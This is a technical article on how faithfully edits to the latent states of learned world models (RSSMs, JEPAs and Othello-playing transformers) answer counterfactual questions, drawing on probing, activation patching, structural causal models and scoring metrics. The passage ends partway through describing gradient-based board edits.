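# Counterfactual fidelity of edits to the latent states of learned world models

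## World models, latent states and edits

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment changes, or one whose internal state tracks that environment. Engineers build such networks for robots, games and driving, and interpretability researchers have found similar structure inside networks that nobody designed as simulators. In both cases the network computes its next prediction from a latent state, a vector of internal activations that represents the current situation. A researcher can change that vector, let the network continue as usual, and take the new prediction as the answer to a "what if?" question. Counterfactual fidelity is the degree to which that answer matches what would have happened in the environment.

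*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a photograph of a diver in mid-air, with the pool out of the frame. Anyone who looks at it expects a splash, and also understands that the same dive with no water below would end in disaster. Suppose a video-predicting network has processed this scene, and a researcher finds the part of its latent state that encodes the water and switches it to "no water". The researcher wants to know what would happen if the pool were empty, so the edit works only if the network predicts a fall onto bare tiles. The network might still predict a splash, because other activations also encode the water and the edit missed them. Or it might change the scene to a gymnasium, because the people who leap with no water below them in the training videos are mostly gymnasts.

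### Simulators and maps

The definition above combines two uses of the term. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a world model is a simulator. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. Engineers train a network on recorded observations and actions to predict what comes next, and they know which component holds the model because they designed it. Interpretability researchers often mean a representation of the environment's current state that forms inside a network trained for another task, such as predicting the next move in a game record. Oh makes a related distinction between explicit world models, which expose a transition function that can be queried for future states, and implicit ones, which do not.

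*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) formally defines the map sense. The definition splits a network $f$ at an intermediate point, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ turns the input into activations $z$ and $f_2$ turns $z$ into the output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$, typically linear, recovers a simplified description of the world from $z$. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and outputs motor commands. The world is a real living room, and the simplified description is the robot's position on a floor plan.

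This definition concerns the inside of the network, not its accuracy. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but that calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. For the same reason, a well-known learned simulator does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense. An edit needs something from each usage, namely a place in the activations that encodes the variable of interest and later computation that turns the changed state into a prediction.

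### Three forms of latent state

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the latent state is a grid of vectors. The network splits its input into tokens (pieces of text, or the moves of a game), gives each position in the sequence a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds until a later layer cancels it. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A variable such as "this square holds a black disc" may therefore lie along any direction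 in the space, and need not have its own neuron.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads take in the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, takes in only the current one. Writing $r_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, and adapting the notation of *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), one layer computes

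$$r_i' = r_i + \sum_{h} H_h(r_i;\, r_1,\dots,r_i), \qquad r_i'' = r_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(r_i').$$

Attention makes transformers awkward to edit. If a researcher changes only the vector at the last position, attention heads in later layers can still retrieve the old information from earlier positions. Li and colleagues found that editing one layer of an Othello-playing transformer worked, but less well than repeating the edit across several layers, and they attribute the difference to this effect. A single vector is only part of the model's state. The complete state at a given layer consists of the vectors at every position, because everything the output depends on passes through them.

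Agents that learn from camera images often carry a more compact state. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, and the Dreamer series of agents took it over. The state has a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a randomly sampled part $z_t$. With $x_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action at time $t$, the version in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which presents DreamerV3, runs as follows (the sign $\sim$ marks a random draw):

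$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prior predicts the latent state from memory alone. When an observation arrives, the model instead samples the state from the posterior, which also depends on the new image. Training penalises the gap between the two distributions so that the prior becomes good enough to use when there is no image.

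The latent state has a deterministic part and a random part, and both were crucial for planning in the 2018 experiments. Without the random part, the model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. The deterministic part helps the model retain information over many steps.

In these equations, a change to $h_t$ alters the prior at the same step, while a change to $z_t$ leaves $h_t$ alone and enters the memory one step later, through $f$. In DreamerV3, $z_t$ is a set of draws from discrete categories, so editing it means replacing one category with another rather than adjusting a value slightly. If the model receives a real observation after the edit, the posterior can restore the fact that the edit removed.

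A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, does without the reconstruction of images. An encoder turns each frame into a vector, called an embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t).$$

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained both parts from raw pixels by minimising the squared distance between $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the embedding of the actual next frame. Giving every frame the same embedding would reduce this distance to zero but make the embeddings useless, so the training loss has a second term that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution.

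The argument for not predicting pixels is that much of an image is unpredictable and irrelevant. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of the exact location of each blade of grass in a field, in contrast to the path of a moving object. Planning without generating pixels is also faster. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot-planning version of V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

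Such a model's prediction is a vector, so finding out what the model predicts after an edit takes a further tool, such as a decoder trained afterwards. When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's predictions for a robot arm and a cube, the overall layout of the scene was preserved, but details like the angle of the arm's tip were partly lost, so a counterfactual question about that angle would have no dependable answer. Their predictor also takes in a short history of embeddings, not only the latest one. As with the transformer, an edit to the newest embedding leaves the older ones unchanged.

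### Rollouts

In a rollout, a world model runs for many steps without new observations by taking its own output as its next input. Oh usefully reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment. An RSSM performs a rollout by drawing each $z_t$ from the prior instead of the posterior, and a JEPA does so by feeding $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into the predictor along with the next action. Hafner and colleagues show a rollout in which DreamerV3 received five images of a maze and the full list of actions, then predicted the next 45 frames.

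Errors accumulate over a rollout because each step starts from the slightly wrong result of the previous one. Maes and colleagues limit this in the usual way, by executing only the first few planned actions and then planning again from a new observation. A counterfactual rollout can seldom be corrected this way, because an event that didn't happen, such as the dive into the empty pool, can't be observed. Unless a simulator can supply the missing frames, any error the edit introduces stays in the rollout and may grow.

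### Reading a variable and changing it

Before editing a variable in a latent state, researchers need to find how the state encodes it. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to recover the variable from the latent state while the network stays fixed. Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel's 192-number embedding on a task in which an agent pushes a block around a plane. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the block's true location and 0.902 with its true angle. A probe with a hidden layer raised the correlation for angle to 0.990. This suggests that the embedding encodes the angle partly nonlinearly, so moving the state along a single direction should edit location more accurately than angle.

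A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as the difference between correlation and causation, and Li and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose the activations consist of two blocks, one of which contains a perfect map of the world, and the rest of the network takes its input only from the other. A probe could then recover the map perfectly, even though the map has no effect on the rest of the network. Li and colleagues add that in a space with enough dimensions, some linear function will probably match some simple aspect of the world by chance.

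This happens in trained networks too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took a vision transformer that counts the objects in an image and moved activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the vectors at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet moving those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but moving the vector of an object that both images shared from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covers only one small network and 20 pairs of images, and Huang and Chang describe their account of the mechanism as preliminary. Still, one clear case is enough to show that information a probe can read from a network isn't necessarily used by that network.

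*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split in a model that judges factual statements. The features most important to a probe overlapped only weakly with the features that the model's output was sensitive to. Deleting the shared features flipped the output substantially more than deleting the same number of features that were important only to the probe.

Interpretability researchers are now largely cautious about what probes show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming these with interventions or other methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but still urge care about what the presence of that information proves.

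### The edit itself

Nearly every intervention in this literature has the same form. Take the latent state $z$, add a change $\delta$, and run the rest of the network exactly as before:

$$z^* = z + \delta, \qquad \hat y^* = f_2(z^*).$$

Here $z$ is whatever the architecture uses as its state, so in an RSSM it includes both $h_t$ and $z_t$. In a rollout, $f_2$ includes all the later steps. The edit must leave $f_2$ unchanged, because a researcher who also corrected the later steps by hand would be supplying part of the answer.

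Methods differ in how they choose $\delta$. It may follow a direction found by a probe, or it may set one coordinate to a fixed value. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment of the second kind on a network that generated product reviews, in which holding a single "sentiment neuron" at zero gave negative text and holding it at one gave positive text. $\delta$ may also be the difference between two runs, as when Huang and Chang overwrote one image's activations with another's, a technique called activation patching. None of these methods guarantees that the network could reach $z^*$ from an ordinary input. The standard for whether an edit is correct is not part of the formula and has to come from the rules of the environment or from a structural causal model, which specifies what depends on what.

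How exact the match must be depends on the purpose of the edit. The least demanding use is to test whether a network uses a representation. If changing the encoded variable moves the output in the way that the variable's meaning predicts, the representation plays some causal part, even if half of the new prediction is wrong. Explaining an agent's choice requires a closer match. Dreamer's actor, the component that selects actions, takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input, so one can edit an obstacle out of the state and check whether the agent still swerves. The explanation fails if the edit also changes the agent's encoded speed, since that change may be why the agent no longer swerves. Planning is the most demanding use. Planners already use rollouts to compare sequences of actions from the current state, and an edit would let them start from a situation that the agent has never observed, such as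 a block lying at another angle. The quality of the plan then depends on the accuracy of the whole edited rollout, including the steps furthest from the edit.

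## What the true counterfactual is, and how a prediction is scored against it

To score an edited rollout, we must first decide what it should have predicted. Suppose a world model of a small boat has learned that a second of throttle moves the boat 2 metres forward and that a second of idling leaves it in place. The pilot opens the throttle for a second, but the boat moves only 1 metre forward because a current that the model can't observe pushes it back. Where would the boat have ended up if the pilot had idled instead?

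If the question is about idling in general, over all the currents the boat might meet, it is interventional, the kind used in planning before acting, and the answer is 0. The counterfactual question is about idling in that particular second, with the current that was running then. Its answer is −1, because the boat would have drifted back a metre.

Editing the latent state does not directly answer either question. A researcher who overwrites the activations that encode "throttle open" learns only what the network outputs after the change. To treat that output as an answer about the boat, the researcher has to decide whether 0 or −1 is correct. A model that has learned averages will tend towards 0.

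Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) object in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that work on language models often conflates these questions. Editing a language model's activations and then sampling again produces new text from a changed model, but it doesn't show how a particular sentence would have read if the changed model had written it.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave counterfactual questions an exact meaning with the structural causal model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define it as a set of variables, each with its own equation:

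$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$, called its parents, and $U_i$ is a noise variable that stands for everything else that affects it. An intervention replaces one equation, for instance by fixing $X_i$ at a constant, and leaves the others as they were. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened.
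2. Action: replace the equation of the variable to be changed.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model with the inferred noise.

For the boat, let $A$ be 1 with the throttle open and 0 with the engine idling, and let the distance be $Y = 2A + U$, where $U$ is the push of the current. The boat moved 1 metre with the throttle open, so $U = 1 - 2 = -1$. Setting $A = 0$ and keeping $U$ gives $Y = -1$. An interventional prediction draws $U$ from its usual distribution instead of inferring it from the observed distance.

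Abduction is usually the hard part. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes it as an inverse problem, since the model computes outcomes from noise and abduction has to infer the noise from the outcome. If several values of the noise fit what happened, the true counterfactual is a probability distribution, and a single predicted outcome can at best match its average or most likely value.

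The noise has to stay the same in both runs because otherwise the difference between them includes chance as well as the effect of the change. If the current can push the boat by anything from −1 to 1, switching from throttle to idling changes the distance by exactly −2 when both runs share the current. With a fresh current in the second run, the difference can be anywhere from −4 to 0.

A simulator makes the true counterfactual easy to compute in principle. The researcher restores a saved state, makes the change and reruns the program with the same random numbers. Restoring the random seed isn't always enough, because the change may alter the order in which the program makes its random draws. The number that set the wind in the first run may then set something else in the second. In a deterministic environment with a fully known state, such as a recorded game of Othello, there is no noise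 to infer, so the interventional and counterfactual answers are the same.

### Random draws between categories

A current is a quantity that one can carry over from one run to the next. It is less obvious what to carry over when chance picks one of several categories, as it does in the discrete part of DreamerV3's latent state or in a language model's choice of the next token. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, whose probabilities depend on the action:

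| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under action $a$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Under action $a'$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent took action $a$ and reached state 2. One way to produce these probabilities is to lay intervals of the given lengths along the line from 0 to 1, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and see where a uniform random number $u$ falls. Reaching state 2 then means $u$ was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under $a'$, that interval belongs to state 3, or to state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders give the same probabilities under each action, so no data could distinguish them, but they imply different outcomes for what would have happened under $a'$.

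State 3 is a strange answer here, since switching to $a'$ made state 3 less likely and left the probability of state 2 alone. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases with a condition they call counterfactual stability: an observed outcome $i$ may switch to $j$ only if the change multiplied the probability of $j$ by more than it multiplied the probability of $i$. The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies this condition. It draws a separate noise value $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$ for each category, with each $u_j$ uniform between 0 and 1, and picks

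$$Y = \arg\max_j\,(\log p_j + g_j).$$

The counterfactual keeps the same noise values but replaces $p_j$ with $p'_j$. The observed outcome doesn't fully determine the noise values, but one can draw many sets of them and discard those that would have given a different outcome under $p_j$. In the example above, the counterfactual outcome remains state 2 with probability $1/1.3 \approx 0.77$ and otherwise becomes state 4.

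Gumbel noise is a reasonable assumption that no data can confirm. Ravfogel and colleagues adopt it for language models largely because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice. They infer the noise behind a sentence under the original model, then use the same noise to generate a counterfactual from an altered model. In one test, they used a method called MEMIT to change weights in the language model GPT2-XL and move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome and the rest left it in Paris. The edit also changed continuations of random, unrelated Wikipedia sentences, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15% between original and counterfactual, even though MEMIT was the most precise method they tried. These side effects would have been hard to detect without shared noise, because two samples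 from the same unaltered model also differ.

A researcher can do the same with an RSSM by recording the noise used for the random draws in an unedited rollout and reusing it after the edit, so that any difference between the rollouts comes from the edit. This controls only the network's randomness. Whether the prediction matches the real episode also depends on the current, the wind and anything else that happened in the environment.

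Shared noise doesn't correct a model that is wrong about the environment. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis, left the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status out of the data, and learned a transition model from 1,000 recorded trajectories. For 10% of the trajectories, the model's counterfactuals implied that a patient who died would probably have lived under a newly learned treatment policy. The new policy was actually worse than the old one. In the case they examined closely, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose variable.

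### What recorded transitions leave undecided

A model trained only on passive video may fail to predict even the effect of an intervention. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result from causal inference that a model can learn which events go together without learning what would happen under another action. Training on recordings that include actions can fix this, provided that the recordings cover the relevant actions and that whoever chose those actions wasn't responding to something hidden from the model. The second condition fails, for example, if a skipper feels a current that the model can't observe and steers against it.

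*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even ideal recordings of this kind don't determine the counterfactual. Let $U$ be a hidden disturbance spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and let action $a$ produce the outcome $Y = U$. Action $a'$ produces $U$ in one possible world and $1 - U$ in another. Each action's outcomes are uniform in both worlds, so the two worlds generate the same data with the same probabilities. But if $a$ produced 0.9, $a'$ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. A recording never contains the outcomes of both actions for the same draw of $U$, so it can't show which outcome under $a'$ goes with which outcome under $a$.

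By the paper's second theorem, the problem remains even if one uses a generative model with its own latent noise, infers that noise from the observed outcome, and reuses it under $a'$. Relabelling the noise separately for each action changes the counterfactuals but leaves every factual prediction the same, so a perfect fit to the data doesn't show that the model's noise corresponds to the same physical disturbance under both actions.

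Any method therefore needs an assumption, and the paper takes one from physics. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a propeller and a current, then over a short time each barely affects what the other does. Let $\mu(z_t, a)$ be an ordinary predictor of the next latent state, here a JEPA. The corrected prediction for the alternative action $a'$ adds the predicted effect of the change, $\Delta$, to the observed outcome:

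$$\Delta = \mu(z_t, a') - \mu(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1}(a') = z_{t+1} + \Delta.$$

The observed outcome $z_{t+1}$ includes the effect of the actual disturbance, and the difference between the two predictions gives the effect of changing the action. The correction requires no retraining. For the boat, it gives $1 + (0 - 2) = -1$, which is the true counterfactual, whereas the model alone gives 0.

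To see how the error depends on the duration $h$ of a transition, write the outcome as

$$z_{t+h} = z_t + h\,v(z_t, a) + h\,w(z_t, \varepsilon) + R_h,$$

where $v$ is the effect of the action, $w$ is the effect of the disturbance $\varepsilon$, and the remainder $R_h$ has a root-mean-square size of at most $Ch^2$ for some constant $C$. Subtracting the outcomes under two actions cancels the term with $w$, since the disturbance is the same in both. The only error left comes from the remainders, so the mean squared error of the correction is at most $4C^2h^4$, given exact predictions from $\mu$. The variance that the disturbance causes shrinks more slowly, as $h^2$, provided that different disturbances have distinguishable effects. Relative to that variance, the error is therefore $O(h^2)$, and for short enough transitions halving the duration cuts it roughly fourfold. The paper also proves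 that no other method using the same information can improve on this rate across all systems of this kind.

The experiments used rendered images of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching robot arm and a container of liquid. After each transition, the simulator supplied the true outcomes of other actions under the same disturbance, which were used only for evaluation. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in these true counterfactual outcomes that a prediction explains. It is computed on quantities such as joint angles and positions.

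| Prediction | $R^2$ across the four simulators |
|---|---|
| World model without the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator average, without the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| Copy of the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Correction with an outcome from another disturbance | −15 to 6% |
| Correction with the observed outcome | 86–96% |

The second row shows the best that any model could do without knowing which disturbance occurred. The correction beats this even with an imperfect model, which is strong evidence that the gain comes from the event itself. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the correction reached 90–94%, but only with sixteen times as much training data.

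The correction fails when the disturbance changes the size of the action's effect. Suppose the boat moved 1 metre in still water because a worn motor delivered half its power. Idling would have left the boat at 0, but the formula still gives −1. With a fault of this kind on the robot hand, the corrected prediction had an $R^2$ of about −12%, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected model. Contact also causes problems, because a slightly different push may miss an object altogether. For the velocities of a block that a robot pushes around a table, the correction's $R^2$ ranged from −44% to 6%, even when exact simulator averages replaced the learned model.

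The choice of which quantities to correct also matters. The cosine of the underwater vehicle's pitch is the same for nose-up and nose-down, so a residual in that coordinate can point the wrong way. Raw pixels are worse, because adding the difference between two average images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred second boat. The paper's best results come from applying the correction after a learned readout has turned the latent state into physical quantities. This suggests that an edit to a latent state may also be easier to check in those quantities.

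Recorded data can reveal some of these failures, such as when outcomes spread more widely under larger commands, but they can't prove that the correction is valid for a given system. The method also covers one transition at a time, and the experiments change actions, not state variables. One could apply the same arithmetic to an edited state by using the difference between the predictions from $z_t^*$ and $z_t$. This assumes that the disturbance affects the edited state as it affected the original, which is doubtful if, for example, the edit moves the boat into the lee of an island.

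### Learning from pairs

If a simulator can replay the same randomness under two actions, a model can learn the missing correspondence from examples. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train models on such pairs. The input is an observed transition $o_i$, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, together with a state $x_i$ and an alternative action $a_i$. The target is the outcome of $a_i$ under the noise behind $o_i$. Training minimises

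$$-\log p_\omega(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, a_i, o_i),$$

and with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the minimum is the true counterfactual distribution for situations like those in training.

Kim and colleagues' motivating example is a planet with three suns, whose chaotic motion brings deadly heat at unpredictable times. Someone who took shelter a day late wants to know whether sheltering earlier would have helped. An ordinary world model would have to predict the suns' motion, whereas a counterfactual model can use the motion that was observed and predict only what sheltering changes. Kim and colleagues prove that counterfactual prediction needs less data when the effects of actions are easier to predict than the environment, and in their experiments counterfactual models also led to better policies.

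For environments that can't replay their randomness, they train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates the next state from random noise. They run it backwards from the observed outcome to recover the noise, then forwards with the new action. They prove that the results can be exact counterfactuals of a structural causal model consistent with the environment. Many such models may be consistent with it, as the worlds with $U$ and $1 - U$ are, and the theorem doesn't establish which one is true. Any of them will do for reducing the noise in a learning algorithm's estimates, which is their purpose, but counterfactual fidelity depends on using the true one. Paired data are therefore much better evidence of fidelity than noise recovered by running the model backwards.

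### Scoring the edit

An edit should give the target variable its new value and should not alter variables that the change wouldn't affect. The prediction should also stay close to the reference counterfactual over later steps. Each requirement needs its own test, because a single average over the whole prediction can hide a failure in any of them.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the first two properties completeness and selectivity and measure them inside the latent state. Suppose an edit should change property $Z$ and leave property $W$ alone. Probes read a probability distribution over the values of each property. Let $\hat P_Z$ and $\hat P_W$ be these distributions after the edit, $P^*_Z$ the intended distribution for the target, and $P_W$ the original distribution for the other property. Then

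$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P_Z, P^*_Z), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_W, P_W)}{m}, \qquad r = \frac{2cs}{c+s}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and $m$ is the largest shift possible for $W$. The reliability $r$ is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is 0 for an edit that does nothing, even though such an edit is perfectly selective.

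Canby and colleagues tested edits to the language model BERT as it filled in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", while preserving the number of "keys". They trained the scoring probes on separate data, balanced so that the two numbers were independent. Separate probes are needed because an edit that follows one probe's gradient will almost automatically produce the intended output from that probe.

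In the last layer, AlterRep, which pushes the state across the boundary of a linear probe, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. FGSM, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, scored 0.89 and 0.40. INLP, which tries to erase the property, scored 0.33 and 0.78. In layers 1 to 9, however, gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M.

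These scores describe only the latent state. An edit can score as complete and still leave the prediction unchanged, as Huang and Chang's counting experiment suggests, so a test of fidelity also has to compare the prediction with the reference.

A selective edit should hold fixed only the variables that the reference counterfactual leaves unchanged. In the sentence about the boy, the grammatical number of "keys" doesn't depend on that of "boy", so any change to it is an error. In the photograph of the diver, emptying the pool shouldn't alter the diver's present height or speed, but it should remove the later splash, so an edit that preserved the splash would be wrong even though it looked selective. In a world model, the set of variables to hold fixed usually shrinks as the rollout goes on.

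For later steps, the natural measure is the distance between the edited prediction and the reference at each step $k$, plotted as a curve. The same graph should show the error of an unedited rollout. If the two curves rise together, the likely cause is the model's usual drift, but if the edited one rises faster, the edit has added errors of its own. An edit can also get the first step right and then fade, when parts of the state that it missed restore the old value. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until no model could match the exact trajectory, so the score should be reported with the number of steps it covers.

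### Comparisons that give a score its meaning

A high score may mean little if a simpler procedure would score as well, so an edit is first compared with making no edit. In the JEPA experiments, copying the observed outcome explained up to 44% of the variance, because some changes of action made only a modest difference. In such a case, an edit that scored 40% would be no better than leaving the prediction alone.

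A random edit of the same size checks whether the direction of the change matters. If moving the latent state equally far in an arbitrary direction alters the prediction as much, the network may just be reacting to a disturbance. A stricter check is to edit the wrong target, using the same method to change another variable, such as the colour of a different disc. The prediction should then follow that variable. A method that produces the desired answer whichever variable it edits isn't changing the variable it is meant to change. The JEPA paper's correction with a shuffled outcome works on a similar principle. With the shuffled outcome, the result falls to between −15% and 6%, which makes the 86–96% convincing.

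The most informative comparison is with the native counterfactual state, the latent state that forms when the model receives the changed situation through its normal input. If $y^*$ is the reference counterfactual, the total error splits into two parts:

$$\hat y_{\text{edit}} - y^* = (\hat y_{\text{edit}} - \hat y_{\text{native}}) + (\hat y_{\text{native}} - y^*).$$

The first part of the error comes from the edit, and the second is the model's own error, which would be there without any editing. A model that has never learned how a boat drifts will give a wrong answer even after a perfect edit. The two parts can also cancel by luck, so the prediction from an edited state may be closer to the truth than the one from the native state, but this isn't a reason to trust the editing method.

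### When there is no reference

For photographs and medical images, nobody can observe the counterfactual. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, instead test properties that hold in every structural causal model. Let $f(x, p, p^*)$ be the image that a model produces when it starts from image $x$ and changes the causes of the image from $p$ to $p^*$. Three conditions should hold:

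- Effectiveness: the new image shows the new causes, so reading them from it gives $p^*$.
- Composition: changing nothing changes nothing, so $f(x, p, p) = x$.
- Reversibility: changing the causes and changing them back restores the original, so $f(f(x, p, p^*), p^*, p) = x$. This holds if each image determines its noise uniquely.

The score for each condition is the distance between its two sides. Effectiveness is the hardest to measure because it requires a way to infer the causes from the image. Monteiro and colleagues use trained classifiers, which make their own errors and may rely on shortcuts.

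*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns its input unchanged gets a perfect score on composition and reversibility. The two tests can be even weaker for latent edits, because adding a fixed vector $\delta$ and then subtracting it restores the state exactly, whatever $\delta$ does to the prediction. They are more useful for edits that write a value. Writing "black" to a square that is already black should have no effect, but often it will have one. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a harder test of composition, which compares making several changes one after another with making them all at once.

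Passing all these tests doesn't identify the true counterfactual. In the example with $U$ and $1 - U$, both worlds satisfy composition and reversibility exactly, and no way of reading the outcomes would score either higher on effectiveness. The conditions can show that a method is wrong, but they can't replace a simulator.

### States that no history could produce

Some edits create a situation that could never have arisen, such as an Othello board that no legal sequence of moves reaches. Pearl's definition still applies, because an intervention replaces the equation that sets a variable and doesn't require a history that leads to the new value. The rules of Othello determine the legal moves from the board and the player to move, so even an unreachable board has a correct set of legal moves. But it has no native counterfactual state, because no legal game would produce one. Without that state,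 a researcher can measure the total error but can't divide it between the edit and the model.

The true counterfactual is less certain when the rules weren't made for the edited state. A physics simulator will usually return some result for a cube placed halfway inside a table, often by throwing the cube out at high speed. That result depends on how the program resolves overlaps, so matching it would be weak evidence of how well the model understands physics.

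Other edits correspond to no possible situation. Canby and colleagues note that erasing the grammatical number of "boy" leaves a noun that is neither singular nor plural, which no English sentence could contain. They think INLP scored much lower than AlterRep for completeness, even though both used the same classifiers, because the scoring probes had no real examples of numberless nouns to learn from. After such an edit, one can still ask whether the network used the erased information, but there is no true counterfactual to compare its prediction with.

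An edited state can also be possible in itself but conflict with the history the model has stored. If an edit turns a white disc black, the transformer's earlier positions still record the moves that made it white. Many legal games may lead to the edited board, and each gives a slightly different native state. If the future depends only on the board, all of these games give the same reference, and averaging over several games avoids favouring one. For a boat in a current, two histories that end at the same position can imply different currents, and so different futures. The question "what if the boat were here?" then has no single answer until the researcher specifies whether the current stays as it was or changes to fit the new history.

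## Editing the board inside Othello-playing transformers

Othello is a good game for testing edits because its rules determine what should follow any change to the board. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A player with no such move passes. The player with more discs at the end wins.

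A 4×4 board is large enough to show what a single edit should do. On the left board below, Black (B) has opened on b1, flipping the white disc on b2, and White (W) moves next. Asterisks mark White's legal moves. The right board shows the same position after an edit changes b2 from black to white.

```
     before the edit        after the edit

       a  b  c  d             a  b  c  d
    1  *  B  *  .          1  .  B  *  .
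    2  .  B  B  .          2  .  W  B  *
    3  *  B  W  .          3  *  B  W  .
    4  .  .  .  .          4  .  *  .  .
```

Before the edit, White can play a1, c1 or a3, each of which traps a black disc against the white one on c3. Changing b2 from black to white means a1 no longer traps anything, while d2 and b4 become legal because they trap c2 and b3 against b2. A faithful edit should make a network predict c1, d2, a3 and b4 as White's legal moves. No legal game reaches the edited board, since Black's first move always flips one of White's two discs.

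### Gradient edits at every layer

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model receives only the moves so far, one token per move, without the board or the rules, and predicts the next move. Because the training moves were random, the ideal prediction divides all the probability equally among the legal moves.

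On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still just 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

Probes were trained to find the board in the transformer's internal vector at the latest move by classifying each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

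These nonlinear probes then guided the edit:

1. Choose a square and its new state, and let $B'$ be the board with that one change.
2. At a chosen starting layer, take the vector $x$ at the last position and adjust it by gradient descent until the probe $p_\theta$ classifies the square as intended:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

3. Put the new vector back, run the next layer, and repeat the adjustment on that layer's output, up to the final layer.

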